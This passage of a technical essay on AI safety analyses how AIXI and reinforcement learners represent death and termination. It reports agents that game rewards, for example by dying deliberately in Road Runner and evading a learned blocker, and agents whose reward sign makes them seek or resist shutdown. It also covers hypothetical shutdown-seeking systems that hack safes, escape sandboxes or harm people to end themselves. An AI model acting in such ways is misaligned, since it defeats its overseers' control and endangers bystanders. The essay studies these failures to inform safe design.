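Two years later, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gave a formal account of death without adding to AIXI's hypotheses. It uses programs already in AIXI's class that run forever without printing another percept. Nobody can remove these programs, because no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will print again. This is a form of the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will finish, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve in general.

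Programs that fall silent leave a gap in AIXI's predictions. Let $\nu(x)$ be the probability that a sequence begins with the string $x$. Under an ordinary probability measure, some symbol $y$ must come next, so the probabilities $\nu(xy)$ add up to $\nu(x)$. A semimeasure has to satisfy only

$$\nu(x) \ge \sum_y \nu(xy),$$

and the empty string may have a probability of at most 1. For an agent, let $h$ be its history so far together with the action it has just taken. The measure loss is the probability missing from the next percept:

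$$L_\nu(h) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid h).$$

Suppose the fruit-picking robot has three programs left. The first has weight 1/2 and predicts fruit, the second has weight 1/4 and predicts a bare tree, and the third has weight 1/4 and never prints again. The robot then assigns probability 1/2 to fruit and 1/4 to a bare tree, and the remaining 1/4 is the measure loss.

Martin and colleagues interpret this quantity as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. A policy can choose the next action only after a new percept arrives, so an agent that receives no percept never acts again. The definition is general because every schedule of risks, such as 1% per cycle on the ground and 5% while climbing, has a semimeasure that matches it.

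### Silence and a reward of zero

Death could also be defined as a state that the agent never leaves and in which it always receives the same percept. Martin and colleagues prove (Theorem 5) that this definition leads to the same behaviour as measure loss if that percept carries a reward of 0.

The proof starts with any environment $\mu$ and builds a version $\mu'$ that has a death state. All ordinary percepts keep their probabilities. The missing probability goes to a new percept, which has a reward of 0 and repeats forever once it has appeared. The probabilities in $\mu'$ therefore add up to 1. Apart from a scaling factor, the value of a policy in $\mu$ is

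$$V = \sum_{k} \sum_{e_1 \dots e_k} \gamma^k \, r_k \, \mu(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k}).$$

Each term is a discounted reward multiplied by the probability of the percepts that lead up to it. In $\mu'$, the terms for ordinary percepts are unchanged. The new terms all end in the death percept, so their reward $r_k$ is 0. Every policy therefore has the same value in both environments, and an agent that maximises value chooses the same actions in both.

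*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the effect on a decision with a small environment. A safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first cycle's reward is multiplied by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on, so an agent that always takes the safe action has an expected total of 1. An agent that always takes the risky action must also survive to collect each reward, so its expected total is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, compared with 2 if it were sure to survive. AIXI would therefore choose the safe action if it knew these odds.

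Theorem 5 supports Xia's claim that endless zero rewards are enough to represent death. An agent that cares only about expected reward treats them the same as the end of its percepts, even though an end may seem a strange way to continue a sequence. Martin and colleagues also conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it. AIXI has no symbol for death and no instruction to value it at 0. Whether 0 is a bad outcome depends on the other rewards available. Martin and colleagues caution that AIXI is incomputable and that the agents people build may behave differently.

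This refutes the claim that AIXI cannot represent death, if death means that no further percept arrives. It does not apply to a robot whose processor fuses while its camera still works, because the robot's percepts continue and no measure is lost.

The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight the silent programs have, which was the subject of the argument about program length. A program can fall silent without an extra instruction to stop. Suppose it simulates the whole laboratory and prints each signal that arrives through the camera's cable. When a simulated anvil crushes the camera, the program waits for a signal that never comes. A program that instead prints "black" whenever the cable is dead might be slightly longer or shorter than the first, depending on how the two read the cable. In a comment under Bensinger's dialogue, Cole Wyeth said he saw no reason why silence couldn't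 sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis.

A few bits of program length can change what the agent does. In the cliff example from the previous section, a belief of about 7% in a worthless afterlife was enough to stop the agent from jumping. By Theorem 5, the same belief in silence has the same effect. Suppose only two programs remain, and one of them falls silent after the jump unless the large reward is at the bottom. If that program is three bits longer than the other, it has about 11% of the weight, and the agent stays on the clifftop. If it is four bits longer, it has about 6%, and the agent jumps.

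### Surviving makes the agent surer that it is safe

AIXI's estimate of its risk of death changes as it learns. Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if its measure loss is zero after every history, and risky otherwise. They prove in Theorem 9 that in any safe environment a computer can simulate, AIXI's estimated chance of dying at the next step falls towards the true value of zero with probability 1, whatever actions it takes.

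In a risky environment, the estimate can fall in the same way. Every risky environment $\mu$ has a safe counterpart, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which removes the measure loss by scaling up the probabilities of the percepts:

$$\mu_{\text{norm}}(e \mid h) = \frac{\mu(e \mid h)}{1 - L_\mu(h)}.$$

In the orchard example, normalization raises the probability of fruit from 1/2 to 2/3 and that of a bare tree from 1/4 to 1/3. Whichever of these the robot then sees, the safe counterpart gave it the higher probability. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the risky world relative to its safe counterpart becomes

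$$\frac{w_\mu}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}} \times \bigl(1 - L_\mu(h)\bigr).$$

The factor on the right is never more than 1, so the ratio can only stay the same or fall, even if the risky world is the real one (Theorem 10). The theorem assumes that both worlds are in the agent's hypothesis class, which Martin and colleagues consider a mild assumption for AIXI.

Suppose an agent gives equal prior weight to a safe world and to one with a 10% chance of death per step, and that the two are otherwise identical. After $n$ survived steps, the ratio is $0.9^n$, and the estimated risk at the next step is

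$$0.1 \times \frac{0.9^n}{1 + 0.9^n}.$$

| Steps survived | Weight of the risky world | Estimated risk at the next step | Chance of surviving this long in the risky world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 35% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

If the agent is in the risky world, the true risk is still 10% in every row. Martin and colleagues explain the error as an observation selection effect. The only event that could be evidence for the risky world is the agent's own death, and the agent cannot learn from that.

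The agent's reasoning is still sound, given its prior. If 1,000 robots run for 50 steps in each world, all 1,000 will survive in the safe world and about five will survive in the risky one. Every survivor concludes that it is almost certainly safe, and all but about five are right. An engineer who starts with the same prior and watches one robot survive should reach the same conclusion. But the engineer can also see a robot die, which shows that it was in the risky world.

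The problem arises when designers put the agent somewhere they know is dangerous. Suppose the danger will last exactly one more step, and a shelter would protect the agent during that step but reduce its future reward by 3%. An agent that knows the true risk is 10% uses the shelter. So does a new agent, which estimates the risk at 5%. An agent that has survived ten steps estimates it at 2.6% and stays outside. The more risk AIXI survives, the more its behaviour may differ from that of an agent that knows the true risk.

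Theorem 11 extends the result from a pair of hypotheses to AIXI's whole class. In any risky environment that a computer can simulate, AIXI's estimated chance of dying at the next step goes to zero with probability 1 as the number of steps grows, whatever actions the agent takes. The proof adds up the expected squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe counterpart over all steps, and shows that the sum is at most $\ln 2$ times the length in bits of the shortest description of the safe counterpart. Since the sum is finite, the differences must shrink towards zero, and AIXI ends up predicting as if it were in the safe world. The bound relies on the Solomonoff prior, so the theorem doesn't apply to every Bayesian agent of this type.

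Few agents in real danger would survive long enough to approach this limit. With a constant risk of 10% per step, the probability of surviving forever is zero. An agent survives nine steps on average, and if describing the safe counterpart takes 100 bits, the bound on the squared differences is about 69, which is too loose to be very informative over so few steps. The gradual shift in Theorem 10 is more relevant to these agents, because it begins with the first risk they survive. Theorem 11 is more informative about an extremely lucky agent, because the same bound holds when averaging only over histories that never end.

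### The cliff the agent has always avoided

These results concern only the risks of actions the agent takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has two actions, one that is always safe and one that is a fatal jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it faces no risk and its survival provides no evidence about the cliff. In the formula for the ratio, the measure loss is 0 at every step and the factor is 1. After a million safe steps, AIXI still gives the deadly cliff as much weight, relative to a harmless one, as it did at the beginning. It has learned that it will go on living if it keeps acting as it does, but not that it would survive the jump.

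AIXI can therefore believe for its whole life that the anvil is dangerous, if it starts with that belief. The example assumes that AIXI never jumps. In the version with two programs, whether it jumps depends on how much longer the silent program is than the other. If it is three bits longer, the agent avoids the cliff and keeps its belief because it never sees evidence against it. If it is four bits longer, the agent jumps at the first opportunity, with no earlier evidence to correct its prior.

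Surviving one danger can also make an agent consider another less likely. Suppose a rescue robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. In one, each climb carries a 10% risk of death and the anvil is deadly. In the other, both are harmless. After the robot survives ten climbs, the weight of the dangerous hypothesis falls from 50% to 26%, so the robot considers the anvil less likely to be deadly without having gone near it.

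A richer set of hypotheses reduces this effect. If we add a third hypothesis, in which climbing is harmless but the anvil is deadly, and weight all three equally, the robot's belief in a deadly anvil starts at 67%, falls to 57% after ten climbs, and never falls below 50%, however many climbs it survives. AIXI's class contains hypotheses of all these kinds, so the result for a real anvil depends on their relative lengths, which nobody has worked out.

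### Missing probability as ignorance

A program may stop producing percepts for reasons unrelated to the agent's destruction, such as an endless search for an even prime number greater than 2. AIXI cannot always distinguish such a program from one that simulates the destruction of its camera. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes death as the mainstream interpretation of measure loss, but reports no known strong argument that the loss tends to match the chance of dying. The paper proposes that it is equally natural to treat the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next.

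The theorems about survival show AIXI becoming convinced that it is safe only if a program's failure to predict a next percept represents death. If it represents ignorance instead, the same calculations show that programs that made no prediction lose weight when a percept arrives, as they should, and the fall in measure loss no longer expresses a belief about danger.

An agent that interprets silence as ignorance still needs a rule for making decisions. It could ignore the silent programs and scale up the probabilities of the rest, as $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ does. It would then never expect its percepts to end, although it could still believe in a death state with a reward of 0. But according to *Value Under Ignorance*, there does not seem to be a canonical way to redistribute the missing probability.

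The paper's main alternative keeps every distribution that is compatible with what the agent knows. In the orchard example, fruit had a probability of 1/2, a bare tree 1/4, and 1/4 was missing. The missing quarter could belong to either outcome or be split between them, so the probability of fruit is somewhere from 1/2 to 3/4. The set of all these distributions is called a credal set, or the core of the semimeasure. The agent then values a policy by its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set:

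$$\oint u \, d\nu = \min_{p \,\in\, \text{Core}(\nu)} \int u \, dp.$$

The left side is a Choquet integral, a form of expected value for probabilities that need not add up to 1. Here $u$ is the utility of a complete history. If fruit has utility 1 and a bare tree has utility 0, this agent values the orchard at 1/2.

When rewards cannot be negative but can be 0, the worst way for a history to continue is with zero reward forever, which by Theorem 5 has the same value as death. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it behaves exactly as it would if it interpreted silence as death, and avoids the anvil just as readily. It does so even though its beliefs leave open whether the anvil would end its percepts.

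The two interpretations lead to different choices when 0 is not a possible reward. In the environment where the safe action gives a reward of 1 and the risky action gives 2, the worst continuation the ignorant agent considers possible after silence is a reward of 1 in every later cycle. It therefore values always taking the risky action at 4/3, compared with 1 for always playing safe. If silence means death, the risky policy is worth only 2/3. The ignorant agent thus takes a 50% risk of ending the interaction at every step, because it assumes that some reward must always follow. The immortality problem returns even though the agent plans for the worst case it considers possible. Negative rewards can also make the two interpretations lead to different choices.

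Designers who interpret silence as death have more freedom to decide how bad death should be. *Value Under Ignorance* extends AIXI from rewards to general utility functions, which under the death interpretation must assign a utility to histories that end as well as to those that go on forever. The paper proves that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future make little difference. A fixed penalty for dying, the same in cycle 10 as in cycle 10 million, violates this condition. The penalty would have to shrink as the agent ages, or the designers would need a separate proof that a best policy exists.

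The ignorance interpretation has a technical advantage. For a large class of utility functions, a computer can approximate the pessimistic value from below with estimates that only rise. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when rewards are negative. The paper describes its analysis as exploratory and acknowledges that this advantage does not directly improve the known results on approximating AIXI.

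They also concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. An agent that chose the most favourable distribution instead would assume that the greatest possible rewards follow whenever its programs stop producing output. If it expected the anvil to stop their output, it would have a reason to drop the anvil.

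## How the sign of the reward makes an agent seek or avoid termination

An agent that values the end of its percepts at 0 will prefer to continue if it expects a reward of 0.5 at every step, and to end if it expects −0.5. Designers usually regard the choice between two such reward scales as arbitrary, which is correct for tasks that never end.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a designer adds a constant $c$ to every reward. If the process never ends, the discounted total of every policy changes by

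$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

The change is the same for all policies, so the best one stays the best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that this is also true when every run has the same length. But if a run can end early and brings no reward afterwards, a policy collects $c$ only while the run continues:

$$V'(\pi) = V(\pi) + c \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k S_k(\pi).$$

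Here $S_k(\pi)$ is the probability that the agent still receives a percept at step $k$ if it follows policy $\pi$. The sum is larger for policies that keep the agent running, so a positive constant favours them and a negative one counts against them. Multiplying every reward by a positive number does not change how the agent ranks policies, because a reward of 0 stays at 0.

Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step with a discount factor of 0.9. Continuing forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 and ending is worth 0, so the agent continues. If the designer subtracts 1 from each reward, continuing is worth −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5 and ending is still worth 0, so the agent ends the process if it can. To restore the original choice, the designer also has to give the agent a reward of −1 at every step after the end. Ending is then worth −10, so continuing is again better by 5.

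| Added to each reward | Continuing | Ending, fixed at 0 | Ending, shifted with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| −1 | −5 | 0 | −10 |

Shifting every reward by the same amount can change the agent's behaviour even if no reward changes sign. Suppose the agent can also choose a dangerous job that gives a reward of 1 per step but carries a 10% risk at each step of ending the process before the reward arrives. Doing this job forever is worth about 4.74, so the agent prefers the safe job, which is worth 5. If the designer subtracts 0.25 from every reward, the safe job is worth 2.5 and the dangerous one about 3.55, so the agent chooses the dangerous job. If the designer instead adds 1, the safe job is worth 15 and the dangerous one about 9.5.

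The same correction follows from a theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that these rewards leave the best policies unchanged in an endless task if they have the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state and the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that tasks with an end need a further condition, and that setting $\Phi$ to 0 in every terminal state is enough. With $\gamma = 0.9$, subtracting 1 from each reward is the same as setting $\Phi$ to 10 everywhere, since 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. If $\Phi$ is instead 0 in terminal states, the last extra reward is 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10.

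### Two theorems about certain death

Martin and colleagues prove what happens at the two extremes for AIμ, an agent that knows its true environment μ from the start. They assume that at every point at least one action has a value other than 0, since otherwise the agent has no interesting decision to make.

Both proofs rely on the lemma that an action certain to end the agent's percepts immediately has value 0, whatever the scale of the rewards. After such an action, every possible next percept has probability 0, and the action's value is a sum in which each term is multiplied by one of these probabilities.

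By Theorem 7, if rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. The fatal action has value 0 by the lemma. By assumption, some other action has a nonzero value, which must be positive because no reward is negative. AIμ chooses the action with the highest value, so it doesn't choose the fatal one.

Theorem 8 states that if rewards are bounded and always negative, AIμ takes an action that brings certain immediate death whenever one is available. A fatal action has a value of 0, while every other action has a negative value because it leaves some chance of a further percept, and all percepts carry negative rewards. The proof requires strictly negative rewards, although Martin and colleagues introduce the result as one about non-positive rewards. If rewards could also be 0, an agent able to reach a place where the reward is 0 forever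 would have no reason to prefer death to going there.

Theorem 7 guarantees less self-preservation than its name, "Self-preserving AIμ", suggests. It does not apply to the dangerous job, where death is possible but not certain, or to an action that gives a reward first and kills the agent one step later. An agent that can receive a reward of 0.5 per step forever will give that up for a single reward of 6 followed by certain death.

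Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best when they run from −1 to 0. Martin and colleagues conclude that the reward range controls the agent's drive to preserve itself. This depends on interpreting missing probability as death. If the pessimistic agent interprets it as ignorance instead, the value of silence shifts with the other rewards. In the example, if rewards originally run from 0 to 1, that agent values silence at 0 before the subtraction and at −10 afterwards, so it continues in both cases.

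### Survival bonuses in imitation learning

Engineers who train agents meet the same zero in their software. Training usually consists of episodes, such as one attempt at walking, which end when the agent reaches a terminal state. Many algorithms store an estimate $\hat v(s)$ of the future reward from each state and, after every step, move it towards the target

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode has ended} \\ r + \gamma \hat v(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

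The first line has no term for future reward, which has the same effect as a death state with a reward of 0. The agent learns to value termination at 0 without any concept of its own hardware or of what could destroy it.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* how much the sign of the reward can distort training when an agent learns to imitate an expert. In the method they examined, a second network, the discriminator, gives each of the learner's actions a score $D$ between 0 and 1, which is higher for actions that look more like the expert's. One common reward formula, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, which gives the learner an incentive to keep the episode going. Another, $\log D$, is never positive, which gives the learner an incentive to end it.

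Their simplest example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A learner can instead go to the second state, return to the first, and go to the second again before going to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives the backward step a reward of 0 because the expert never takes it. The learner collects about 0.3 each time it moves from the first state to the second, and about 0.48 for moving to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, so the learner earns more by taking the detour than by copying the expert.

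They then trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. The discriminator was untrained and always output 0.5, so every step brought the same positive reward and the agent had no information about the expert. The agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and outperformed an agent trained to copy demonstrations directly. An engineer who saw only the score might have concluded that the agent had learned from the expert.

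The same positive formula failed completely on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block in as few frames as possible, despite 600 demonstrations that people had recorded in virtual reality. A third formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, allows both signs but tends to produce the opposite failure. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes a beginner from an expert, so most rewards are negative, and agents commonly learn to end the episode early. This is close to what Theorem 8 describes, except that the agent has to discover how to end the episode by trial and error.

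Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the problem by adding an explicit state after the end of the episode and letting the discriminator learn its reward from the demonstrations. This state gets a good reward if the expert finishes quickly and a bad one if the expert keeps going. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate its human teachers. The formula for turning $D$ into a reward remained an open design choice, and *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for better formulas.

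Rewards learned from human judgements have a similar weakness. In one method, people compare pairs of video clips of equal length, and a program infers rewards that explain their choices. Adding a constant to every reward changes both clips' totals equally, so the comparisons cannot reveal what the constant should be. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of a task with a penalty of 1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. If the program learns a reward of +1 per step instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests adding an endless series of steps with a reward of 0 after termination. One clip may then contain more steps from before termination than the other, so the constant affects which clip people should prefer.

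*Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) instead recommends that the engineer tune the value assigned to termination like any other setting of the algorithm. It recommends a lower value when rewards are positive and the agent should avoid termination, and a higher value when rewards are negative and the agent should finish quickly.

### Time limits and lost lives

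Some episodes end only because the engineers stop them, usually to start again from a different position. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) called it a common mistake to treat these timeouts as real endings. A robot that is walking well when time runs out then learns that its position was worth nothing beyond the last reward, even though it could have kept walking.

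The correction is to use the first line of the target only when something in the environment ends the episode, and to keep the estimate of future reward when a time limit ends it. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper this way in episodes of only 200 steps, and the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. When they instead set a fixed limit and showed the robot how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but the episode ended before the fall could reduce its reward.

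They isolated the effect in a task with two states. In the first, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It cannot leave the second state, where it receives a penalty of 1 at every step. An agent that knows the time limit should jump at the last moment, so that it collects the reward and the task ends before any penalty. If the agent instead expects the task to continue indefinitely and gives enough weight to future rewards, it should never jump.

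*Arrive and Survive* (2026) finds a related error in contrastive reinforcement learning, where an agent learns which future goals tend to follow from its actions. If a fall ends an episode, the goals that would have come later are missing from the data. An algorithm that learns only the relative frequency of the remaining goals overestimates the agent's chance of reaching them. The safe counterpart $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ discards the missing probability in the same way. Two corrections that restore this probability improved both survival and goal-reaching in simulated navigation and movement tasks. The only safety information they used was a signal that a failure had occurred. The method counts an episode that reaches its time limit without a failure as survived, and the paper leaves a better treatment of time limits to future work.

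In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on the Atari game Space Invaders, which gives the player several lives. They ended the learning episode each time the agent lost a life but let the game continue. The agent therefore learned as if it could score no more points after a death, even when it had lives left. It underestimated its future, whereas AIXI supposedly overestimates its own. With positive rewards, this underestimate encourages the agent to stay alive.

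Their Road Runner agent learned to die on purpose. The player runs from a coyote and scores points by eating birdseed, and dying at the right moment makes the agent repeat part of Level 1. Level 2 takes a long time to master, so the agent scored more by dying and replaying the easier level than by staying alive. Earlier researchers had seen this behaviour too. The agent died to collect more positive rewards, not to stop receiving them. Ending the learning episode at each lost life would have removed this incentive, because points from the replay would no longer have counted in favour of dying.

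Saunders and colleagues tried to block these deaths. A person watched the agent play for about 4.5 hours and stopped it from making fatal moves on Level 1, and a neural network then learned to do the same. After 16 million frames, the agent got round the network by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. This presumably worked because the network did not detect the danger in such an unusual position. Correcting errors in the training data reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without oversight. In a separate test, penalising death by more than any score the agent could achieve also reduced deaths but did not eliminate them.

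*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites another experiment, in which returning to the start of the game had the opposite effect. The agents were rewarded for encountering the unfamiliar. Death only sent them back to the start, but they learned to avoid it because the start was already too familiar.

None of these agents needs a model of itself. In each case, the training set-up determines the value of dying, either through the rewards that follow death or by counting no rewards after it. An agent can therefore seem to fear or welcome death without having any belief about its own continued operation, so its behaviour is poor evidence that it has solved the immortality problem. Changing the rewards or the software can reverse that behaviour without changing what the agent knows about the world.

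### An agent that prefers to be switched off

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could base a tripwire on Theorem 8, meaning a mechanism that stops an AI system once it becomes dangerously capable. Existing proposals require designers to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, and a sufficiently intelligent agent might get around it. An agent with only negative rewards would need no such condition. Once it was competent enough to destroy itself, it would have a reason to do so instead of improving itself further.

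Suppose an agent receives −0.2 per step while it does useful work and −0.5 per step while it looks for a way to end its percepts. With a discount factor of 0.9, working forever is worth −2. If each step of searching has a probability $p$ of success, searching is worth −0.5/(0.1 + 0.9$p$), which is better than −2 only when $p$ exceeds 1/6. The agent therefore works until it becomes good enough at escaping, then stops working and ends itself. Raising the reward for work to −0.1 moves the threshold to about 0.44, so the designers have some control over it. But the agent may become able to harm people before its probability of ending itself reaches the threshold.

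Martin and colleagues add that an agent of this kind "will pose a safety risk in itself", and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. If the agent receives a reward of −0.5 per step, reaching a switch three steps away gives it a return of about −1.36, while blowing up the building in one step gives it −0.5. The agent prefers the explosion because its rewards don't account for the people inside. If it expected more negative rewards after a restart, it would also have a reason to stop anyone from restarting it.

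*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) develops the idea into a proposal for AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. In one of their examples, designers lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only with cryptographic codes, and offer the AI access in return for useful work. If the AI learns to hack, it will use that ability to open the safe and press the button. They also argue that a system that has shut itself down can't then take extreme measures to make sure it succeeded, whereas a system with the goal of making a thousand paperclips might do so after making them.

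Goldstein and Robinson suggest training an AI to seek shutdown by rewarding it for pressing a shutdown button, but recognise that it might come to value pressing the button itself. It could then disable the mechanism and press the button without shutting down. Negative rewards might avoid this problem, since pressing a disconnected button would not stop the negative rewards. Goldstein and Robinson also warn that an AI that regards its copies as itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure none remain.

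Rewarding progress toward shutdown could also keep such a system running. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that is supposed to shut down but also receives some reward for steps that usually lead to shutdown. It may keep repeating those steps and never shut down, much as the imitation learner gained reward by going back and forth before reaching its goal.

Conitzer's version uses two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner one is weak enough for any worrying capability to provide a way out, and the shutdown button is just outside it. The outer one is as strong as possible. Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers who follow this plan will never create a dangerous system, but it requires four assumptions:

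- Every dangerous level of capability lies above some lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system between those two levels before they build a dangerous one.
- That system escapes and presses the button at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong and uses them to show how the plan could fail. The developers might overlook a dangerous capability, or a new system might be so much more capable than the last that they never test anything in between. The system might delay its shutdown to change the world first, or create other AI systems to make sure it succeeds. After a shutdown, the developers might strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. This last failure seems especially likely if a company loses money whenever its product switches itself off.

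A tripwire also has a drawback when nothing goes wrong. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that technical solutions for getting AI systems to accept shutdown greatly reduce performance. Conitzer considers that an AI might spend all its time looking for the button, but expects that designers can arrange its goals so that it soon gives up and does its work. The threshold of 1/6 has this effect in the example.

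Designers might prefer an agent that doesn't care whether it continues. In the table, this happens only when they subtract exactly 0.5. Any other value gives the agent a reason to seek or avoid termination. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems that suggest the difficulty is general. Agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even at a cost to themselves.

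The immortality problem threatens the tripwire more directly. Theorem 8 concerns an agent that knows which actions will end its percepts, whereas AIXI has to infer which ones will. If AIXI expects to keep receiving −0.5 per step after an anvil crushes its hardware, it has no incentive to drop the anvil.

Suppose two programs remain, and only one stops producing output after the blow. Dropping the anvil reduces the agent's reward by 0.5 whether or not it works, and if it fails, the agent goes back to work at −0.2 per step. Dropping it is worthwhile only if the program that stops has more than 1/6 of the weight. If that program is two bits longer than the other, it has 1/5 of the weight and the agent drops the anvil. If it is three bits longer, it has 1/9, and the agent keeps working no matter how dangerous its other abilities have become.

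## Learning about fatal actions that can be tried only once

An agent with no false beliefs about death may still not know which of its actions are fatal. A commenter under Bensinger's posts argued that this ignorance is the real source of the anvil problem. On this view, the problem affects anything that learns by trial and error in a world with irreversible mistakes, whether or not it can represent itself. A learner's model of the world starts out inaccurate, or it would have nothing to learn, and it may be wrong about fatal actions. An anonymous AIXI specialist agreed that any learner, including a human, might drop the anvil before finding out that this is bad.

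The commenter described such worlds as non-ergodic. In an ergodic environment, the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. The commenter thought an agent in a non-ergodic environment needs prior knowledge, just as people know without trying it that cutting off a finger would be bad. Providing that knowledge seemed harder to the commenter than the next step, giving the agent a model of itself.

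Bensinger replied that no living person has experienced death, yet people predict and avoid it, partly because evolution made them afraid of certain things and partly because they see others die and infer that they could die too. The commenter answered that people have an innate concept of death and assume that being dead brings little reward, then learn from experience how their bodies work and what can kill them.

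Two hypothetical robots each face a red lever and a green lever, one of which drops an anvil on whoever pulls it. The first robot understands its own hardware perfectly but doesn't know which lever is fatal, so if it has to pull one, it has an even chance of destroying itself. Seeing the red lever crush another robot would tell it which lever to avoid, as Bensinger says, but this requires another robot to be crushed first. The second robot has seen the red lever crush ten others, yet it still calculates as if it would go on making choices after being crushed. More such observations may not help it, although an innate low value for being crushed would. The commenter is therefore right that an accurate self-model doesn't make trial and error safe, but this doesn't show that an inaccurate one is harmless.

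### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines the first robot's problem in terms of regret, which is how much less reward an agent can expect than the best policy for the same environment would earn. If an agent learns its environment, its regret grows more slowly than time, so its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. A trap is a state that, once entered, makes regret grow in proportion to time, however well the agent acts afterwards.

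Kosoy's example resembles Hutter's HeavenHell and has two actions, $a$ and $b$. In one world, $a$ brings a reward of 1 at every step, and taking $b$ even once sends the agent to a state where it receives 0 forever. In the other world, $a$ and $b$ are swapped. If a learner takes $a$ first with probability $p$, it falls into the trap at once with probability $1-p$ in the first world and $p$ in the second. Over $T$ steps, its expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

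$$\max(p,\,1-p) \times T \;\ge\; \frac{T}{2}.$$

The learner's expected loss in one of the worlds is at least 500 of the 1,000 available units of reward. More time doesn't help, because the learner gets its first evidence from the action that may be fatal. Prior knowledge helps only if it is correct. A learner that starts 99% sure that $b$ is the trap will take $a$, which is fatal in the second world. These results hold regardless of what the learner believes about its hardware.

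Kosoy explains that most guarantees for reinforcement learners avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing time into episodes. With episodes, either the environment resets after each one, or the analysis compares the agent with the best policy available from the state its earlier mistakes left it in. In the latter case, an agent that destroys itself in the third episode has no regret in the fourth, because no policy could do better from there. Algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not if the algorithm controls a spaceship or performs surgery.

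### Why thorough exploration is fatal

Since no learner can be sure of avoiding traps, one might ask only that it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it is. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even this weaker standard has fatal consequences. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

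$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1 as $t$ grows. Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of the agent's policy and $V^*_\nu$ is the value of the best one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of these differences shrinks to zero. An agent in a trap satisfies the strong standard immediately, since the best policy does just as badly there.

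Asymptotic optimality requires endless exploration. Suppose a robot has pulled a lever three times without benefit and never pulls it again. Some computable environment matches everything the robot has observed but would give the maximum reward forever after a fourth pull. In that environment, the gap between the robot's value and the best possible value never shrinks to zero, so its policy isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal robot must therefore pull the lever a fourth time and, by the same argument, a fifth. This holds even if the fourth pull is extremely unlikely to bring any reward, because the standard applies to every computable environment, however improbable.

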